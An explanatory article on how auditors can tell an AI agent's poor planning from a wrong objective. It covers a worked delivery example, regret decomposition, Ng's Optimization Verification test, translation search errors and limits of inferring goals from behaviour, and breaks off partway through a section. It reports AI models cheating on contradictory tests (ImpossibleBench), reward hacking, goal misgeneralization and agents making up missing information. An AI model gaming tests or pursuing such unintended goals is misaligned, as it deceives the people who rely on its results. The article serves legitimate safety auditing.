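# Telling planner error from a wrong objective when auditing an AI agent

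## What can be at fault when an agent does something unexpected?

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses actions to bring about some result. Examples include a chess program, a robot that carries parcels, and a language model that uses tools to repair software. When an agent does something that neither its builders nor its users expected, an auditor, meaning anyone who has to find out why, faces several possible explanations. The agent may have searched badly for a good course of action or run out of computing time. It may have searched well but pursued the wrong objective. Or it may have worked as it should but been given an outdated map, an ambiguous instruction, or an impossible task.

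From the outside these can look alike. They need different repairs, and a repair aimed at one fault can make another worse.

### Objective, world model, planner

An agent's decision depends on three components. The objective is a rule that scores outcomes. The world model predicts what each action will lead to. The planner is the procedure that uses the objective and the world model to choose actions.

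In some systems the world model, objective and planner are separate pieces of software. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, give the 2018 agent PlaNet as an example. PlaNet has a learned estimate of the current state, a learned transition model (its world model) and a learned reward model (its objective). At every step it generates many possible sequences of actions, uses the transition model to predict where each would lead, adds up the reward that the reward model assigns along the way, and refines its proposals. An auditor can inspect each piece separately. A single neural network that maps observations straight to actions is not divided this way, and Ngo and colleagues treated how far such networks plan towards goals as an open question. For such an agent, "its objective" may be only the auditor's best description of what the behaviour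 achieves.

An audit involves two objectives. The intended objective, U, is what the people responsible for the agent want it to achieve. The agent's objective, R, is what its decision process scores or pursues, whether someone wrote it down or the agent learned it in training.

Take an invented example. A delivery agent has three plans for reaching a customer, and a higher score is better.

| Plan | Score by U | Score by R | Regret by U | Regret by R |
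|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 10 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Shortcut through a pedestrian area | 2 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Long detour (the agent's choice) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

The company cares about speed but much more about not hitting anyone, so the safe route has by far the highest score under U. R gives pedestrians too little weight, so the shortcut narrowly scores highest under R. The agent takes the detour, which is not the best plan under either U or R.

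Regret is the value of the best available choice minus the value of the choice made, and it has to be calculated under a specified objective. The detour's regret is 10 − 4 = 6 under U, which is what the company lost, and 9 − 5 = 4 under R. The regret under R is the planner approximation error, which is the value lost, measured by the agent's own objective, because the planner did not find the best plan.

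Part of that error can come from chance. Monte Carlo tree search, a widely used family of planners, estimates the value of an action from rollouts, each of which is one sampled continuation of events. With only a handful of rollouts, a few unlucky samples may make the shortcut look worse than the detour, and a second run with different random numbers may reverse the order. Error that changes from run to run in this way is called search noise. A compute limit is a bound on rollouts, depth, time or reasoning tokens (the units of text that a language model writes while working on a problem) that stops the planner before it finds the best plan. A tighter limit usually leaves more noise, but a compute limit can also cause error without any noise. For example, a planner that looks exactly five streets ahead and uses no random numbers will miss the shortcut every time if the advantage only shows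 up on the sixth.

### When the objective is wrong

Objective misspecification is a difference between R and U that changes which plan is best. Doubling every score in R would not by itself be misspecification, because it wouldn't change any decisions. The delivery table does show misspecification, because the best plan under R is different from the best plan under U.

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a small experiment that shows how easily an observer can mistake planner error for a wrong objective. A simulated agent learns by trial and error to cross a five-by-five grid. It earns 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for falling into a pit, which ends the episode, and loses 0.1 for each step. When Jueng changed the pit's reward to +5, the agent ended up in a pit in all ten runs, even though the goal was still the better choice. With later rewards discounted by 5% a step, the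 eight-step path to the goal is worth 6.38 and the four-step path to a pit about 4.0. The pit was nearer, and falling in ended the episode before the agent could discover the better path. Jueng first misread this case as reward hacking, the standard name for collecting reward in a way the designer did not want. At a pit reward of +20, the pit path is worth 16.86, so the best policy is to head for the pit, and the agent again did so in all ten runs. The best policy switches from the goal to the pit at a pit reward of 7.774.

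The +5 edit still contributed to the failure, since the same algorithm learned to reach the goal under the original rewards. A change to R can leave the best plan unchanged and still cause a weak learner to fail, which is one reason to be wary of claims that a failure has exactly one cause.

R sometimes differs from U because a person wrote R down wrongly. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts such errors into three types, any of which could have produced the delivery agent's R. The written reward may include the right considerations in the wrong proportions, as it would if R gave pedestrians too little weight. It may use the wrong measure for the right concept, as it would if R measured danger by past collisions when the company means the chance of a future one. Or it may apply the right measure over too small a domain, as it would if R checked for pedestrians only on roads,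 since the shortcut isn't a road.

A person can write a wrong objective without being careless. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) describe a basic source of the problem, the gap between the behaviour people expect from an agent and the behaviour its stated objective produces. For example, a manager who believes that a robot cannot physically enter a pedestrian area will see no need to penalise it for going there. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) goes further with a case in which a user is confused about what the buttons in the agent's environment do. In that case, no reward function would both lead the agent to the desired outcome and seem correct to the user. Showing the written objective to its author and asking "is this what you meant?" would not uncover that fault.

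R can also be wrong when the written reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use that term for a system that behaves as though it were optimising an unintended goal, although it received correct feedback throughout training. The unintended goal fits the feedback in training but not in some new situation. For example, an agent rewarded only for collecting a coin learns to run to the end of the level, where the coin usually was. Suppose that in the delivery agent's training the fast streets were always the empty ones. Feedback that correctly punished danger could then have taught it to take the fast street, and an auditor who read every line of the reward code would find no error.

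Both kinds of gap between R and U count as objective misspecification here, though *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses "misspecification" only for the written kind. It also points out that one system can have both, when an imperfect goal also generalises badly. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides a model's consistent error into the model's departure from the training objective and that objective's departure from the intended one.

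### Splitting the loss

The company's loss of 6 mixes a bad objective with a bad choice under that objective. To separate them, consider what a perfect planner would have done with the same R. It would have found the shortcut, which is worth 2 by U. Subtracting that figure and adding it back gives an identity that holds for any agent and any pair of objectives:

U(best for U) − U(chosen) = [U(best for U) − U(best for R)] + [U(best for R) − U(chosen)]

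For the delivery agent this is 10 − 4 = (10 − 2) + (2 − 4), or 6 = 8 + (−2).

The left-hand bracket is the objective term. It is never negative, because no plan scores higher under U than the one U ranks highest. The right-hand bracket, the planner term, can take either sign, and here it is negative. An agent with the same objective and flawless search would have cost the company 8, whereas this one cost 6. Poor search reduced the damage from the wrong objective by a quarter, so an auditor who saw only the detour would underestimate the problem.

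The planner term is easy to confuse with planner approximation error, because both measure the same slip from the shortcut to the detour. Planner approximation error measures it by R, is 4 in this case, and is never negative. The planner term measures it by U, under which the slip was an improvement of 2. If R and U agree on the best plan, the objective term is zero and the planner term is the whole loss.

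A weakness of the identity is that its planner term is a remainder. It covers every cause of a difference between the plan R ranks highest and the plan the agent chose, and bad search is only one such cause.

### Causes that imitate these faults

Suppose the delivery agent's map showed both the safe route and the shortcut as closed. The detour was then the only plan left on that map, so the planner made no mistake in taking it. The identity still gives −2, but that figure now reflects a false belief, caused by an error in the world model or in the information that feeds it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a system that jokes about death to a user without knowing that the user is at a funeral. The paper classes this under "mistakes", where the system did not know that its output would do harm, and keeps "misalignment" for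 harm whose reasons lie in the system or its training. These labels don't exactly match the division between beliefs and goals, because the paper counts a false belief as misalignment if training put it into the system. An auditor who borrows the labels should therefore check what they cover.

Agents that store notes between tasks can pick up false beliefs long after training. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites a study in which the effect of poisoned entries in a shared memory was mistaken for misalignment of the model. Operators who make this mistake may retrain the model instead of quarantining the memory, which leaves the bad entries in place for the retrained model.

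Failure taxonomies do not always separate these causes either. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) classifies more than 3,600 failure records from agents. It sensibly distinguishes pursuing the wrong objective from reasoning with wrong beliefs, such as a misunderstanding of what a database query does. However, its "alignment" group includes both redefining the goal and inventing information to fill a gap. Making up a missing postcode for a delivery, for example, is bad behavior, but on its own it is little evidence that the agent had the wrong objective.

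Ambiguous instructions are a different problem, because they leave U itself unclear. Suppose the brief asks the agent to deliver by noon and to avoid busy streets, but only busy streets get there by noon. Whichever instruction the agent follows, someone will think it has the wrong objective. It doesn't settle much if the agent mentions the conflict, because a model can name a conflict and still pick one option without resolving it. For that reason, *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, records whether a reply flags the conflict, hedges or stays silent.

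The task itself may also be impossible. In *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025) imagine a warehouse robot that keeps failing to deliver packages. Its model may lack information about slippery tiles, its path planning may be poor, or a pallet may be blocking every path, in which case retraining won't help. They say people often blame the agent by reflex. To check whether the task is possible, they give it to a separate search program that has the same available actions as the agent but doesn't use its model, and see whether the program finds a safe plan. Finding one is good evidence that the task was possible, but failing to find one is weaker evidence that it was impossible, because the search has a depth limit. Even when the verdict is "agent error", the cause could still be a missing feature in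 the world model or a wrong reward.

When a task is impossible and its instructions are unclear, an agent can behave very much as if its objective were corrupt. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests in programming tasks so that they contradict the written specification. No honest solution can pass, so every pass counts as cheating. In one set of tasks, the prompt told models to follow the specification, pass all tests and leave the tests unmodified. GPT-5 and o3, two OpenAI models of that year, both cheated more than 85% of the time. The rates stayed above 85% when the researchers dropped the demand to pass the tests, which suggests that the models weren't merely choosing between incompatible instructions. The rates fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3 under a stricter prompt that told the model to look for flawed tests, stop if it found any, and explain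 what was wrong with them.

Much, but not all, of what looked like a settled preference for passing tests therefore depended on whether the model had been told what to do when stuck. On a harder set of tasks built from real software projects, GPT-5 still cheated on 54% under strict wording, compared with 66% under looser wording. Models have changed a great deal since, so these rates shouldn't be applied to current ones, but an auditor should still reword the instruction before concluding anything about the objective.

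*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) has a longer list of nine categories of failure, including the world model, the environment and the evaluator that graded the run, and lets a reviewer name a primary cause and contributing ones. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) is stricter. Under its rule, an automated judge finds the first failure and records a broken environment, a wrong grader, a bad tool or a dropped instruction as a "non-model fault" even if the agent also made a mistake. This stops people from blaming the agent for an error it didn't cause, but it also discards the agent's own mistake, which might be what matters next time.

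It seems better to consider several causes than to settle on one. The forum post *My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation* argues for this using a simulated game of hide-and-seek, in which the hiders exploited a glitch to throw a ramp the seekers needed out of the play area. Commentators usually attribute this to a badly specified reward. The game's physics were also broken, and fixing either the reward or the physics might have prevented it.

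### Why the repair depends on the cause

In the delivery table, improving the planner helps the company at first, but a perfect planner leaves it worse off than the worst one does. The worst planner picks the detour, which has the lowest R and is worth 4 by U. A middling planner picks the safe route, which ranks second by R and is worth 10. A perfect planner picks the shortcut, which has the highest R but is worth only 2.

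Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that something similar happens with a common way of spending computing power on language models. Best-of-N sampling draws N candidate answers and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. Here the reward model plays the part of R, the true quality of the answer plays the part of U, and N is the compute. Once N is large enough, and leaving out constants and logarithms, they bound the regret under the true reward by

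C/N + ε√N

where C measures how thinly the model's ordinary answers cover the good ones, and ε is the typical error of the reward model on those answers. The C/N part is the cost of not searching enough, and it shrinks as N grows. The ε√N part is the cost of searching hard with a faulty score, and it grows, because a larger sample reaches further into the unusual answers where the reward model is most likely to be badly wrong. An upper bound can be pessimistic, so Huang and colleagues also construct problems in which regret really does grow at that rate. In their tests on school mathematics questions, accuracy rose with N and then declined, while the chosen answers went on scoring well with the reward model.

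The same paper also offers a more cautious selection method whose guarantee does not weaken as N increases. But the danger extends to other kinds of search. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) treats best-of-N as the one-step case of a broader family of searches, and cites earlier work in which deeper tree search with a learned value function also made decisions worse. The danger can also arise outside search. Ngo and colleagues observe that if an agent like PlaNet has a biased reward model, improving its world model may only help it plan more competently towards the wrong goal. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* looks for cases where true reward drops as an agent's capacity increases, including sudden drops with no gradual decline as a warning.

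For an agent that lacks ability or information, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends greater capability as a major part of reducing mistakes. That would be right for a delivery agent with a sound objective and a weak planner. Correcting only R may not be enough when the planner is also weak, since a planner that missed a plan worth 9 may well miss one worth 10. But if both need fixing and the company upgrades the planner first, the agent will reliably drive through the pedestrian area until the company corrects R.

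## Does the agent's own objective rank the intended behaviour higher?

Splitting the company's loss into an objective term and a planner term requires the best plan under U and the best plan under R, which an auditor rarely has. An easier check needs only one behaviour that was clearly better than what the agent did. Andrew Ng's *Machine Learning Yearning* (2018), a guide for engineers, calls this check the Optimization Verification test.

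### The Optimization Verification test

The test has three steps.

1. Pick a case in which the agent did badly and find a reference behaviour for it, meaning a plan or trajectory that people know to be better by the intended objective.
2. Score both the reference and the agent's output with the agent's own objective, R.
3. Compare the two scores. If the reference scores higher, the search is at fault, because a higher-scoring option existed and the search did not return it. If the reference scores the same or lower, the objective is at fault, because it does not favour the better behaviour.

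Ng's first example is a speech recogniser. The system gives every possible sentence a score, such as the estimated probability that the speaker said it. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 50,000^N sentences of N words, too many to score one by one. The system therefore uses beam search, which builds sentences a word at a time and keeps only a fixed number of the highest-scoring beginnings. Suppose the speaker says "I love machine learning" and the system writes "I love robots". If the true sentence has the higher score, beam search dropped it, and keeping more beginnings might help. If "I love robots" has the higher score, more searching won't make the system choose the true sentence, and the engineers should work on the scoring.

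Engineers would run the test on every error in a set of examples and count how many come from each cause. In Ng's example, 95% of the errors come from the scoring function and 5% from the search, so the engineers can expect even a perfect search to remove only about 5% of the errors.

The comparison also works for an agent that acts over time. Ng describes a helicopter that learns to land with its engine off. Its hand-written reward penalises crashes and trades off factors such as smoothness and landing accuracy. Suppose the learned landings are rougher than a human pilot's. If the reward function scores the pilot's trajectory above the learned one, the learning algorithm has failed to find a high-reward way to fly. Otherwise, the trade-off in the reward function is wrong. Ng points out that the pilot's landing only has to be better than the machine's, not perfect.

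*Advice for applying Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Ng, also uses a helicopter example, but checks the simulator first. If a controller flies well in the simulator but badly in the air, the problem is in the simulator, and comparing scores isn't necessary yet. The delivery agent's map plays the same role as the simulator. The safe route's real outcome scores 8 under R, but if the map wrongly shows that route as closed, the planner works with a much lower score. An auditor can detect this by scoring the reference twice, on its real outcome and on the outcome that the agent's world model predicts. A large gap between the two scores points to an error in the world model.

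### What each verdict leaves open

For the delivery agent, with the safe route as the reference, R gives the safe route 8 and the detour 5, so the test indicates a search error. This is correct, because the planner missed a plan worth at least 3 more than the one it found. But if an engineer then perfects the search, the agent will take the shortcut, which R scores at 9. The test compares only the reference and the agent's output, so it can't detect a third plan that scores higher than both.

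The test can also point to the objective when the search is at fault. Suppose the company has corrected R so that it scores the three routes as U does, at 10, 2 and 4, and the agent still takes the detour. The auditor doesn't think of the safe route and uses a canal path as the reference. The canal path is worth 6 by U, but because of one leftover mistake R gives it only 3. Since 3 is less than the detour's 4, the test points to the objective. R's score for the canal path is wrong, but a perfect planner with this R would still take the safe route, so the whole loss of 6 came from the search.

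Ng's advice that the reference need not be the best possible behaviour is therefore safer for diagnosing planner error than for diagnosing a wrong objective. Any reference that outscores the agent's output under R proves that the planner missed a better-scoring plan. A reference that scores lower proves only that R ranks those two plans in the wrong order, which may or may not affect which plan R ranks first. If the reference is the best plan under U and still scores lower, R must rank some other plan first, though the planner may have missed that plan as well.

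The auditor can fix this by also finding and scoring the best plan under R. In a small problem, an exact search can find that plan. In a larger one, the auditor has to approximate it with a much stronger search than the agent's own. For the delivery agent, this search finds the shortcut and gives the two figures from the previous section, a planner approximation error of 4 under R and a loss of 8 under U that would remain even with a perfect search.

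A search that is stronger but not exact supports weaker conclusions. Its results give only a lower bound on the planner's error. If it finds a harmful plan with a higher score under R than the plan that is best under U, then R is wrong. If it finds only good plans, the auditor has some reassurance, but the search may have missed a harmful plan with an even higher score.

### Machine translation as a worked case

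In a well-documented machine translation example, the search hid a bad objective. The systems are from 2019 and long out of date, but the experiment is unusually clean because the researchers could find the exact best output under R.

A neural translation model of that kind assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the source sentence and the words already written. The score of a whole translation is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. Here, R is this score, U is the quality of the translation, and the planner is usually beam search. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) replaced beam search with an exact search, which is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring translation. The logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, so a translation's score can only fall as it gets longer. The program can therefore discard any unfinished translation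 that scores below a finished one, along with all its continuations. It uses the beam search result as the first finished translation for this comparison. Exact search is too slow for everyday use but practical for an analysis.

They ran it on all 2,169 sentences of a standard English-to-German test set. A "search error" is a sentence for which the method failed to find the highest-scoring translation. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

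| Search method | Search errors | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (keeps one beginning) | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search (keeps ten) | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

Beam search missed the highest-scoring translation for more than half the sentences. Exact search removed all of those errors, but BLEU fell from 30.3 to 2.1 because the highest-scoring translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences. An engineer who saw only the number of search errors would try to improve the search. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that translation systems of this type needed "just the right amount of beam search errors". Widening the beam hardly changed the error count. Keeping 100 partial translations took ten times as long as keeping ten and still missed the best score for 53.6% of sentences.

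The empty translation scores best because it consists of a single end marker, while every word in a real translation lowers the score. For source sentences of more than 40 tokens, the best-scoring translation was almost always empty. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many of the best-scoring ones were still much too short. Dividing the score by the length of the sentence, a popular fix, got rid of the absurd outputs. But on the roughly half of the test set where they could run the comparison, exact search with this fix reached a BLEU of 36.4, below the 37.0 that ordinary beam search reached without it.

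Three other models with different designs or sizes had the same fault, giving their highest score to an empty translation for 25.8% to 47.7% of sentences. The model that translated best of the four had the lowest rate.

### What later work on decoding found

Calling this an objective problem leaves open which part of the objective is wrong. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argued that much of the problem came from the rule "output the single most probable translation" and not from the probabilities themselves. When they drew translations at random according to the model's probabilities, the samples matched human translations fairly well in length and choice of words. For most sentences, none of the 1,000 samples was empty, and for the rest, about one was.

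They then kept the same network but changed the decoding rule to minimum Bayes risk, which draws a set of sample translations and outputs the one most similar, on average, to the rest. An empty translation does badly because it resembles none of the others. With only 30 samples per sentence, this method roughly equalled beam search on average across their test sets. It did better for language pairs with little training data, and worse between English and German.

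An auditor who finds that R is wrong should therefore check how the system builds R before retraining anything. In this case, the learned probabilities described reasonably well how people translate, but someone had turned them into an objective by deciding that the system should output the most probable sentence.

*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) showed that even a perfectly trained model can give its highest score to junk. For example, a scientific paper might have 2^100 equally good abstracts, while one in a trillion training examples is one of ten junk texts. A perfect model would give each junk text a probability of about 10^−13 and each good abstract less than 10^−30. Sampling from the model would produce junk about once in a trillion tries, but an exact search for the most probable text would return junk every time. The more ways there are to do a task well, the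 less probability each good answer gets, and the more easily a single bad answer can score higher than all of them.

Yoshida and colleagues also ran exact search on larger language models. The highest-scoring reply of LLaMA-7B, an early open model, was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. For two versions trained further to follow instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. The researchers also searched for the highest-scoring texts of a fixed length in a translation model and a story-writing model. These texts were nearly always fluent if the length was sufficient, but the search was computationally feasible only for texts of up to 12 tokens.

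If the objective was the problem, repairing it should make searching worthwhile again, and later results fit that prediction. In *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), Eikema and Aziz found that considering more candidates helped under their rule, which had no equivalent of the "beam search curse", where translations get worse as the beam gets wider. *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (2025) instead adjusted the model so that its probabilities followed translation quality. Beam search with five partial translations did worse than picking the best of ten samples before the adjustment, and about as well as picking the best of 100 afterwards. Engineers have often left the fault in place, though. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) reports that most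 production systems still use plain beam search and keep only 4 to 10 partial translations.

A repaired objective can also be wrong. Many systems now use an automatic quality metric to choose among candidate translations, which makes the metric the new R. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) found in *Adding Chocolate to MINT* that when a system selects its outputs this way, the metric's scores become less correlated with human judgement. Evaluating with a different but related metric does not reliably avoid the distortion. In *When is more search useful?*, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) study how many candidates each sentence needs. Their main experiment with minimum Bayes risk decoding uses the same metric to choose translations and to grade them, so they warn that the gains may not carry over to other metrics.

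The same caution applies to the first step of Ng's test, judging whether the reference is better. That judgement has to come from people or from a measure that the agent's search has not exploited. Otherwise the auditor is comparing R with something close to R and will find few disagreements.

### Where a reference comes from when nobody has solved the task

For a speech recogniser, the auditor can use the correct transcript as a reference, and for the helicopter, a human pilot's flight. Many tasks have no human solution, so the auditor has to get a reference from somewhere else.

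An example of the intended behaviour can come from another program. Another version of Ng's slides describes a spam filter that throws away too much genuine mail. A second filter, trained by a different method, does better on the measure the developer cares about, but the developer wants to keep the first for reasons such as speed. The developer can score the second filter's learned settings with the first filter's training objective. If they score higher than the first filter's settings, the first filter's training didn't find the best settings for its objective. If they score lower, the first filter did well on an objective that doesn't match what the developer wants.

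A reference can also come from a stronger planner. A model checker is a program that computes exact results from a precise formal description of an environment. In small environments, it can compute the value of every situation and rank every available action. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) uses one to grade what language models say about an agent's decisions. The auditor has to be clear about which objective the planner is given. With R, a strong planner returns the plan that this agent would find with a perfect search. To provide a reference, the planner needs a statement of U that people trust, at least for the task at hand. A partial statement such as "reach the customer without hitting anyone" is often enough.

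Mehta and colleagues use a partial statement of that kind in a separate search program that checks whether a task was possible. This check can change an audit's result a lot. In one test, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on lava, and it failed about 6,800 of 10,000 randomly generated tasks. The search program found no safe path in any of the failed tasks, so none of the failures were the agent's fault.

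Next, they deliberately damaged the agent. One version could not perceive the lava, a second had no penalty for stepping on it, and a third had both defects. All three failed the same number of solvable tasks on average, about 2,138. The method correctly assigned these failures to the agent, but the failure counts did not show whether the agent had a bad picture of the world or a bad objective. Mehta and colleagues intended the method only as a first sorting of failures. An auditor who can read R could use the safe path that the search program found as the reference in Ng's test.

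An agent with the wrong objective can even fail less often than one with the right objective. In a simulation of aircraft avoiding collisions, the agent with a deliberately damaged reward made about 125 errors, compared with 263 for the original. The damaged version flew faster and covered more distance, which happened to keep it clear of the other aircraft.

The quality of the reference planner matters too. In Flappy Bird, a game where a bird must fly through gaps between pipes, the search program ran out of time on about 7,700 of the 10,000 tasks, leaving them unclassified. With a limit of 30 minutes per task, it classed 817 tasks as impossible, while a simpler search did so for only 20. The program also cannot handle environments with any randomness, so Mehta and colleagues could not classify the failures of a simulated walking robot.

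### Cheaper tests for learned policies

In software testing, an "oracle" is whatever decides if a program's output is right. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) studies oracles for learned action policies, which are typically neural networks that pick an action in each situation. It treats a situation as a bug if the policy does worse from there than the best possible plan would. Deciding that in general is as hard as finding the best plan, so the practical aim is a check that can prove some bugs with less computation.

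One such check uses an easier version of the same task, which planning researchers call a relaxation. Suppose the delivery agent takes 12 minutes when Mill Street is closed and 15 minutes when it is open, with everything else the same. Opening a street cannot remove any route, so the 12-minute route was still available, and we can tell that the 15-minute run was worse than necessary without knowing the fastest route. Eniser, Gros and colleagues developed this idea in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (2022) to distinguish a policy's bad decisions from failures that no policy could have avoided. Eisenhut and colleagues automated the construction of related situations. Their checks found bugs much faster than existing search-based checks, and combining the two worked even better in almost all cases.

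*Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues, 2022) studies another check, oracles that use optimistic and pessimistic bounds on how well the best plan can do. If any method has found a 12-minute route, the best route takes 12 minutes or less, so a 15-minute run must be a bug. If the straight-line distance takes 11 minutes at top speed, an 11-minute run cannot be a bug. An 11½-minute run stays undecided until someone tightens one of the bounds. More recently, *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann) adds oracles that compare policies.

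These checks can miss bugs. For example, a policy that takes the same 15-minute detour whether Mill Street is open or closed passes the relaxation check even though its route is terrible. Different checks also catch different faults. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) compared two kinds of check on robots that follow spoken or written commands. Checks on the final state mostly caught unfinished tasks and steps in the wrong order. Checks that compared runs on related tasks caught more problems with how the robot moved and handled objects.

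Nearly all of this work measures performance by an objective the tester chose, such as plan length. Both a policy that plans badly and one that plans well for a different goal will fail by that measure. An oracle of this kind can show that the agent could have done better, and can often supply the better behaviour, but the auditor still has to score that behaviour under R to find out why the agent failed.

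### Reading the agent's objective

All of this requires reading R, or at least approximating it. In translation, the network computes the score during normal operation. An auditor can run a written reward function on any recorded trajectory, including a human's. With an agent like PlaNet, the auditor can feed the reference through the reward model and get the total reward.

The written reward is a riskier stand-in for the agent's own objective when the agent is a trained network that doesn't use that reward while acting. The coin-collecting agent from the previous section learned to run to the end of the level. The written reward ranks a run that collects the coin above one that misses it, so by Ng's test, the learning algorithm is at fault. That is right about training, which failed to produce a high-reward policy. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the agent needs to plan better,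 because better planning might only get it to the end of the level faster, still without the coin. For such agents, the "search" verdict covers everything between the written reward and the behaviour, including learning a wrong goal.

An approximate R can still be useful if the auditor knows roughly how far off it may be. Suppose each estimated score for the delivery agent could be wrong by 1 in either direction. The safe route's 8 and the detour's 5 differ by 3, more than the combined error of 2, so the auditor can still conclude that the planner's search missed a higher-scoring route. The shortcut's 9 and the safe route's 8 differ by only 1, so the auditor cannot establish the more dangerous fault, that R ranks the shortcut higher.

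The test's result also depends on how the auditor estimated R. If the auditor inferred R only from the agent's behaviour, assuming that the agent chose well, the inferred R will rank the agent's own output at or near the top. The reference will then almost never outscore that output, and the auditor will blame the objective even if the agent searched badly.

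## Can behaviour alone tell a poor planner from a wrong objective?

When auditors cannot read an agent's objective, they have to infer it from what the agent does. The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that explains the observed behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes its use on 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the estimates improved route quality by 16–24%.

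Such methods usually assume that people choose well, or nearly well, by their own standards, but an auditor investigating a failure can't take that for granted.

### Any objective can fit any behaviour

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a planner as a function p that turns a reward R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. They had human preferences in mind, but the argument applies to any agent. An observer who knows π completely still has to work out which planner and which reward produced it.

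Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy π and any reward R, some planner outputs π when given R. Their one-line proof uses a planner that ignores its reward and always outputs π. Since that planner works with every reward, knowing the policy doesn't rule out any reward.

They also give three "degenerate" pairs, which fit any policy while explaining nothing about it:

- An indifferent planner, which outputs π whatever the reward, paired with a reward of zero for everything.
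- A greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.
- An anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, paired with the negative of the greedy planner's reward.

For the delivery agent, which took the detour, the possible explanations include these:

| Explanation | Safe route | Shortcut | Detour | How the planner chooses | Planner approximation error |
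|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual R, weak planner | 8 | 9 | 5 | Misses the better routes | 4 |
| Intended objective, weak planner | 10 | 2 | 4 | Misses the safe route | 6 |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | Always takes the detour | 0 |
| Greedy | 0 | 0 | 1 | Takes the highest score | 0 |
| Anti-greedy | 0 | 0 | −1 | Takes the lowest score | 1 |

All five accounts predict the detour. On the greedy account the agent planned perfectly, and on the anti-greedy account it made the worst choice available. The difference between the top two rows matters most in practice, because a perfect planner would help the company only if the second row were true.

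### Why simplicity and more observation don't settle it

The usual way to choose among explanations that all fit is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward generates the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. The degenerate pairs come close to that minimum, since each needs only a program for the policy and a few extra lines, so a preference for simplicity won't rule them out.

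Preferring the simpler explanation won't separate an objective from its exact opposite either. If we reverse the sign of the true reward and change the true planner to reverse it again before planning, the behaviour stays the same, and the program describing the planner and reward is barely longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann also checked other measures of simplicity. Counting running time as well as program length does not help, and neither does limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but probably not mixtures of them.

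They also conjecture that the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify the size of every human bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This argument seems less persuasive for software with a short search routine and a short scoring formula, where the true pair of planner and objective may be one of the simplest explanations. But the true pair would be only a few lines of code shorter than the degenerate pairs, which is weak evidence for a diagnosis.

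Watching the agent in more places helps if it plans perfectly, because an objective that explains its routes in one town may not explain its routes in another. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, cite a result that an observer who can design the environments can, in principle, identify the goal. The observer must see everything, and the agent must maximise its utility perfectly and carry its goal unchanged into every new environment. Arghal and colleagues think language-model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions.

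Without the assumption of perfect planning, the extra observations may add nothing. The true pair and its sign-reversed version predict the same behaviour in every town, because the two reversals cancel out. The indifferent planner can also fit anything the agent does in a new town, since its policy is just a record of what the agent does.

People nevertheless judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible planning. An auditor needs the same kind of assumptions to tell a poor planner from a wrong objective.

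### Modelling an imperfect planner

The most common assumption is that the agent is noisily rational, or "Boltzmann-rational". Such an agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. With the delivery agent's R and β = 1, it would take the shortcut on 72% of runs, the safe route on 27% and the detour on 1%. An auditor could calculate the gaps between the scores from those frequencies.

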